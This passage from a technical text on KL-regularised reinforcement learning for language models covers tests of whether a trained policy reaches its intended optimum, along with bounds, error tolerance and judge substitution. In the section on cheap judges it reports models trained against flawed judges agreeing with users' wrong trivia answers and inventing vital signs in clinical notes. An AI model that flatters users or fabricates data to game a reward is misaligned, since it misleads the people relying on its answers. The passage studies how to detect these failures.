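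Two further checks don't require knowing the optimum. Adding 10 to every reward should leave the final policy unchanged, and so should multiplying both the rewards and β by 10. GRPO fails the second check because its normalisation cancels the change in the rewards but not the change in β.

### The constancy test

For a large model, nobody can compute π* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms of the formula for the optimum and moving log Z to one side gives a quantity that anyone can compute for a single answer:

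c(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log π(y).

At the optimum, c(y) equals log Z for every answer to the same prompt, so its variance is zero. Conversely, if c has the same value for every answer that the reference can produce, and the policy produces no others, then π is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β) and must be π*.

In the two-answer example, with rewards of 1 and 0:

| Policy | c(A) | c(B) | Difference |
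|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 |
| Reversed penalty | 1.519 | 0.962 | 0.556 |
| Optimum | 1.434 | 1.434 | 0 |

The difference is the error in the policy's log-odds. The average of c under π is J(π)/β, and near the optimum, the shortfall in J is roughly β/2 times the variance of c. For the reversed penalty, this estimate is 0.012, close to the true shortfall of 0.011.

When the test fails, plotting log(π/π_ref) against the reward for answers to one prompt can help find the cause. At the intended optimum, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β. A straight line with a smaller slope suggests too strong a penalty or unfinished training. The reversed penalty produces a curve that steepens at high rewards. Scatter among answers with equal rewards suggests that something other than the reward, such as length, affects the policy.

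The test is too strict for many real runs. At β = 0.001, the log-odds between two answers whose rewards differ by 1 should differ from the reference model's by 1,000, which no ordinary training run would reach. A developer can repeat the run with a larger β that puts the optimum within reach. The test also needs exact log-probabilities. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in stages, do not provide them for whole trajectories, so *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes a substitute based on how well the model reconstructs masked text. A constant c would then show only that the substitute matches the target.

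### How samples can miss a neglected answer

The result depends on which answers the developer samples. Suppose there are three answers with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.5. The optimum gives A and B 0.468 each and C 0.063. A trained policy has almost abandoned B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the trained policy | 0.881 | 0.000001 | 0.119 |
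| c(y) | 1.028 | 14.717 | 1.028 |

If the developer draws 10,000 answers from this policy, there is a 99% chance that B will not appear. Without B, the measured variance is zero, even though the policy omits nearly half of what the optimum would produce. More samples barely help, because the true variance of c under this policy is only 0.0002. The variance is 41.6 for answers drawn from the reference.

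A bound from Dandapanthula and colleagues explains the difference. They prove it for models trained on imperfect rewards, but it applies here too, since every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. In the notation used here, the shortfall in J is at most

(β/2) × coverage factor × variance of c under the sampler.

The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under any policy on the path from π to π* to its probability under the sampler. It is about 470,000 for samples from the trained policy and 2.6 for samples from the reference, so a small variance means little when the samples come from the trained policy.

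Reference samples have the opposite weakness, because they rarely include answers that were unusual before training made them common. The test should use both kinds of sample, and preferably answers from other models or training runs too.

### Training on the test

The variance of c can also serve as a training loss. Zhang and colleagues minimise it, multiplied by β², within each group of answers to a prompt. They prove that π* is the unique minimiser for any sampler that can produce every answer the reference can. Unlike in GRPO, the group size does not affect the target, because the average sample variance is proportional to the true variance for any group of two or more answers.

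Zhang and colleagues describe the coverage condition as easy to meet, since language models give every token a positive probability. This is true for the theorem, but the policy that gives B almost no probability also meets the condition, and training on its samples would almost never correct the mistake.

The idea began in control theory. *Path Integral Control and State Dependent Feedback* (2014) shows that under the best control, every random path has the same total cost if the cost includes the noise term from Girsanov's theorem. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where r(x)/β = x and the best control is 1, a path that ends at 1 + W has

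c = (1 + W) − W − ½ = 0.5,

whatever the value of the noise W. With a control of 0.5, c is 0.375 + 0.5W, which varies from path to path. This version also works for image models, where the probability of a finished image is unavailable but the probability ratio of a path is not.

*Solving high-dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs using neural networks* (2020) introduced the log-variance divergence, which is the variance of the log ratio between two path measures under a third measure that the developer chooses. It is infinite unless the two path measures assign positive probability to the same events. Taking the logarithm before the variance can make estimates more robust in high dimensions.

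A related loss, trajectory balance, comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to build objects with probabilities proportional to a reward. It is the squared difference between c and a learned estimate of log Z. *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024) contrasts it with VarGrad, which minimises the variance of the log ratio over a batch and needs no separate estimate of Z. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023) reached a similar loss because Z differs for every scheduling problem and a wrong estimate could reverse the direction of the gradient. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) applies the batch version to language models, using answers that can come from older policies.

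According to *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026), the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 were trained with a version that replaces β log Z with the average reward. In this version, the reference is the policy that generated the answers. The substitution is exact while the current policy equals that reference, and approximate after small updates. Training to convergence on answers from a fixed reference would move the optimum. In the two-answer example with rewards of 1 and 0, A would have a probability of 0.833 instead of 0.881.

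### Bounds on the normalising constant

The constancy test can show that a policy is not optimal, but a value for Z would show how far away it is. Rearranging the earlier identity for J gives

KL(π, π*) = log Z − J(π)/β.

Samples from π are enough to estimate J. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) develop a lower and an upper bound on log Z in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*.

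The simplest lower bound draws K answers from some proposal distribution q and gives each the weight π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/q(y). The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, so the logarithm of this average is, on average, at most log Z. The upper bound replaces one of the K answers with an exact sample from π*. This makes large weights more likely, and the average logarithm is then at least log Z. In the two-answer example, with the reference as the proposal and log Z = 1.434, the bounds are:

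| Answers, K | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.762 |
| 2 | 1.217 | 1.598 |
| 8 | 1.393 | 1.471 |

The policy from the reversed penalty has J/β = 1.413. With eight answers, its divergence from the optimum could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.059. With 100 answers, the range narrows to roughly 0.018 to 0.024, which excludes 0, so the policy can't be the intended optimum.

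For long texts, simple weighting needs far too many samples. Sequential Monte Carlo builds K texts in parallel and, after each token, copies the promising ones and drops others. A learned "twist" function estimates how promising an unfinished text is. Its ideal value is proportional to z in Todorov's equation, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's completions. Poor twist functions make the estimate of Z noisier but do not bias it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on toxic stories, which their small story-writing model rarely produces. Simple weighting of the model's own samples generally found no story that met the threshold, but proposals based on learned twists gave tight bounds.

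A lower bound on log Z gives a lower bound on the divergence, so it can prove that a policy has missed the optimum. Proving that a policy is close to the optimum requires an upper bound.

The developer can compute the upper bound given an exact sample from π*. If the reward has a known maximum r_max, rejection sampling can provide one by drawing answers from the reference and accepting each with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). This suits tasks where a program marks answers right or wrong, provided the reference is right often enough. With Zhao and colleagues' toxicity threshold, it could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Exact samples are also available for some tasks that involve generating earlier text from later text. For example, to test a model that fills in text before a given ending, the developer can draw a complete text from the reference and hide its first part, which is an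 exact sample for that ending. For a learned reward with strong optimisation, there may be no practical way to get an exact sample.

Zhao and colleagues used the bounds to compare PPO with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which, like DRIFT, minimises KL(π*, π) instead.

| Task | PPO, KL(π, π*) | PPO, KL(π*, π) | DPG, KL(π, π*) | DPG, KL(π*, π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
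| One-star reviews | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Filling in text | 19.37 | 14.07 | 13.27 | 4.90 |

Neither method reached the optimum on any task, so a positive distance does not by itself show that the target moved. Measuring the KL divergence in both directions helps, because KL(π*, π) is large when a policy rarely gives answers that the optimum often gives. On the last task, KL(π*, π) was almost three times as high for PPO as for DPG, though DPG could also train on exact samples there.

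### How much error to tolerate

A reward model is only an approximation, so it makes little sense to demand that a reformulation be far more exact than the reward. Suppose the reward of every answer is wrong by at most ε. Each weight exp(r(y)/β) is then wrong by a factor of at most exp(ε/β), and so is Z. The probability of any answer is their ratio, so its logarithm changes by at most

2ε/β.

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, 2ε/β is 4, so errors in the reward can change an answer's odds by a factor of up to e^4, or about 55. The worst case is an answer whose reward is 0.1 too high while all the others are 0.1 too low. If its probability under the correct reward is 1%, these errors raise it to about 36%.

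The constancy test can compare the spread of c with the possible error in the reward. Since Z is the average of exp(c) under π, log Z lies between the smallest and largest values of c, so if c varies by at most δ over all answers, no log-probability is wrong by more than δ. If the reward could be wrong by 4, a spread of 0.2 is minor but a spread of 10 is not. Errors smaller than the reward error can still matter, because they can add up and a reformulation may push in the same direction on every prompt.

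*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies the same sensitivity without a penalty. If two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them the only optimal action. A policy that split its probability equally between them then has to move at least half of it. Xu also proves that an entropy bonus removes these jumps. For a single choice with a bonus of weight β, a reward change of at most ε moves at most ε/(2β) of the probability. The same bound holds for a KL penalty with a fixed reference.

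At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that limit is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The penalty makes the optimum shift gradually instead of jumping, but a small change in the objective can still move it a long way. Keeping the change below 0.1 would take a β of at least 0.5. When β is zero, as in TRL's default, tied answers mean there is no unique optimum to test, and two correct runs can end with quite different policies.

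### Cheap judges in place of costly ones

Replacing an expensive reward h, such as an expert's opinion, with a cheaper judge j is also a reformulation. The two rewards have the same optimum only if h − j is constant across the answers to each prompt, so a developer can test a judge by collecting both scores for a sample of answers. Like the constancy test, this test can miss differences on answers that are rare in the sample. In the earlier example of a faulty judge, a sample of 100 of the reference's answers for experts to label would include only about one bad output.

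Dandapanthula and colleagues measured the effect in a trivia task that they could solve exactly. The user first states a wrong answer, and the model can give only the correct answer or the user's. The original model, Qwen3.8-27B, was wrong 3.1% of the time, while the exact optimum for a judge that favours agreement, at β = 0.25, was wrong 37.7% of the time. The researchers then replaced the judge's score with the true one wherever they had a label. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%.

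Their alternative, envelope sampling, favours answers that could become common if the judge were somewhat wrong. It samples each answer in proportion to the highest probability the answer would have at the optimum of any reward close to the judge's. With 256 labels chosen this way, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 with the original model.

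In a more realistic task, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs. A stronger model scored only eight notes, and another model rewrote the judge's instructions based on those scores. The table shows the results after 128 DPO updates.

| Source of the eight notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
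|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

A language model, not physicians, assigned the quality score, so the costly judge in this experiment was a stand-in for them. But both revised judges raised the completeness score, and an evaluator who looked only at that score would have missed the invented measurements.

### Why equal scores do not show equal optima

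Very different policies can have the same average score. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the reference policy gives each the same probability, and β is 0.5.

| Policy | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Optimum | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.788 | 0.654 |
| Another policy | 0.788 | 0 | 0.212 | 0.788 | 0.497 |

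The last two policies have the same average reward, but one gives the worst answer more than twice as often as the optimum does and has a lower J than the untrained reference. Reporting each policy's divergence from the reference would have revealed the difference, since the divergence is 0.266 for the optimum and 0.581 for the other policy.

Because the maximiser is unique, a policy with exactly the optimum's J must be the optimum. Using this as a test requires knowing log Z and measuring J very precisely, especially when β is small. At β = 0.05, a policy with a divergence of 1 from the optimum has a J only 0.05 below the optimum's. Two trained models with the same J may also both fall short of the optimum in different ways.

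More benchmarks do not solve the problem if they all measure similar things. After training on PickScore alone, Adjoint Matching and Shin and colleagues' efficient version of it scored within 3% of each other on all five measures in the paper, but none of these would detect a loss of variety.

Scores are more useful when the theory predicts a change. It predicted one when Shin and colleagues removed the terminal correction, and PickScore barely rose.
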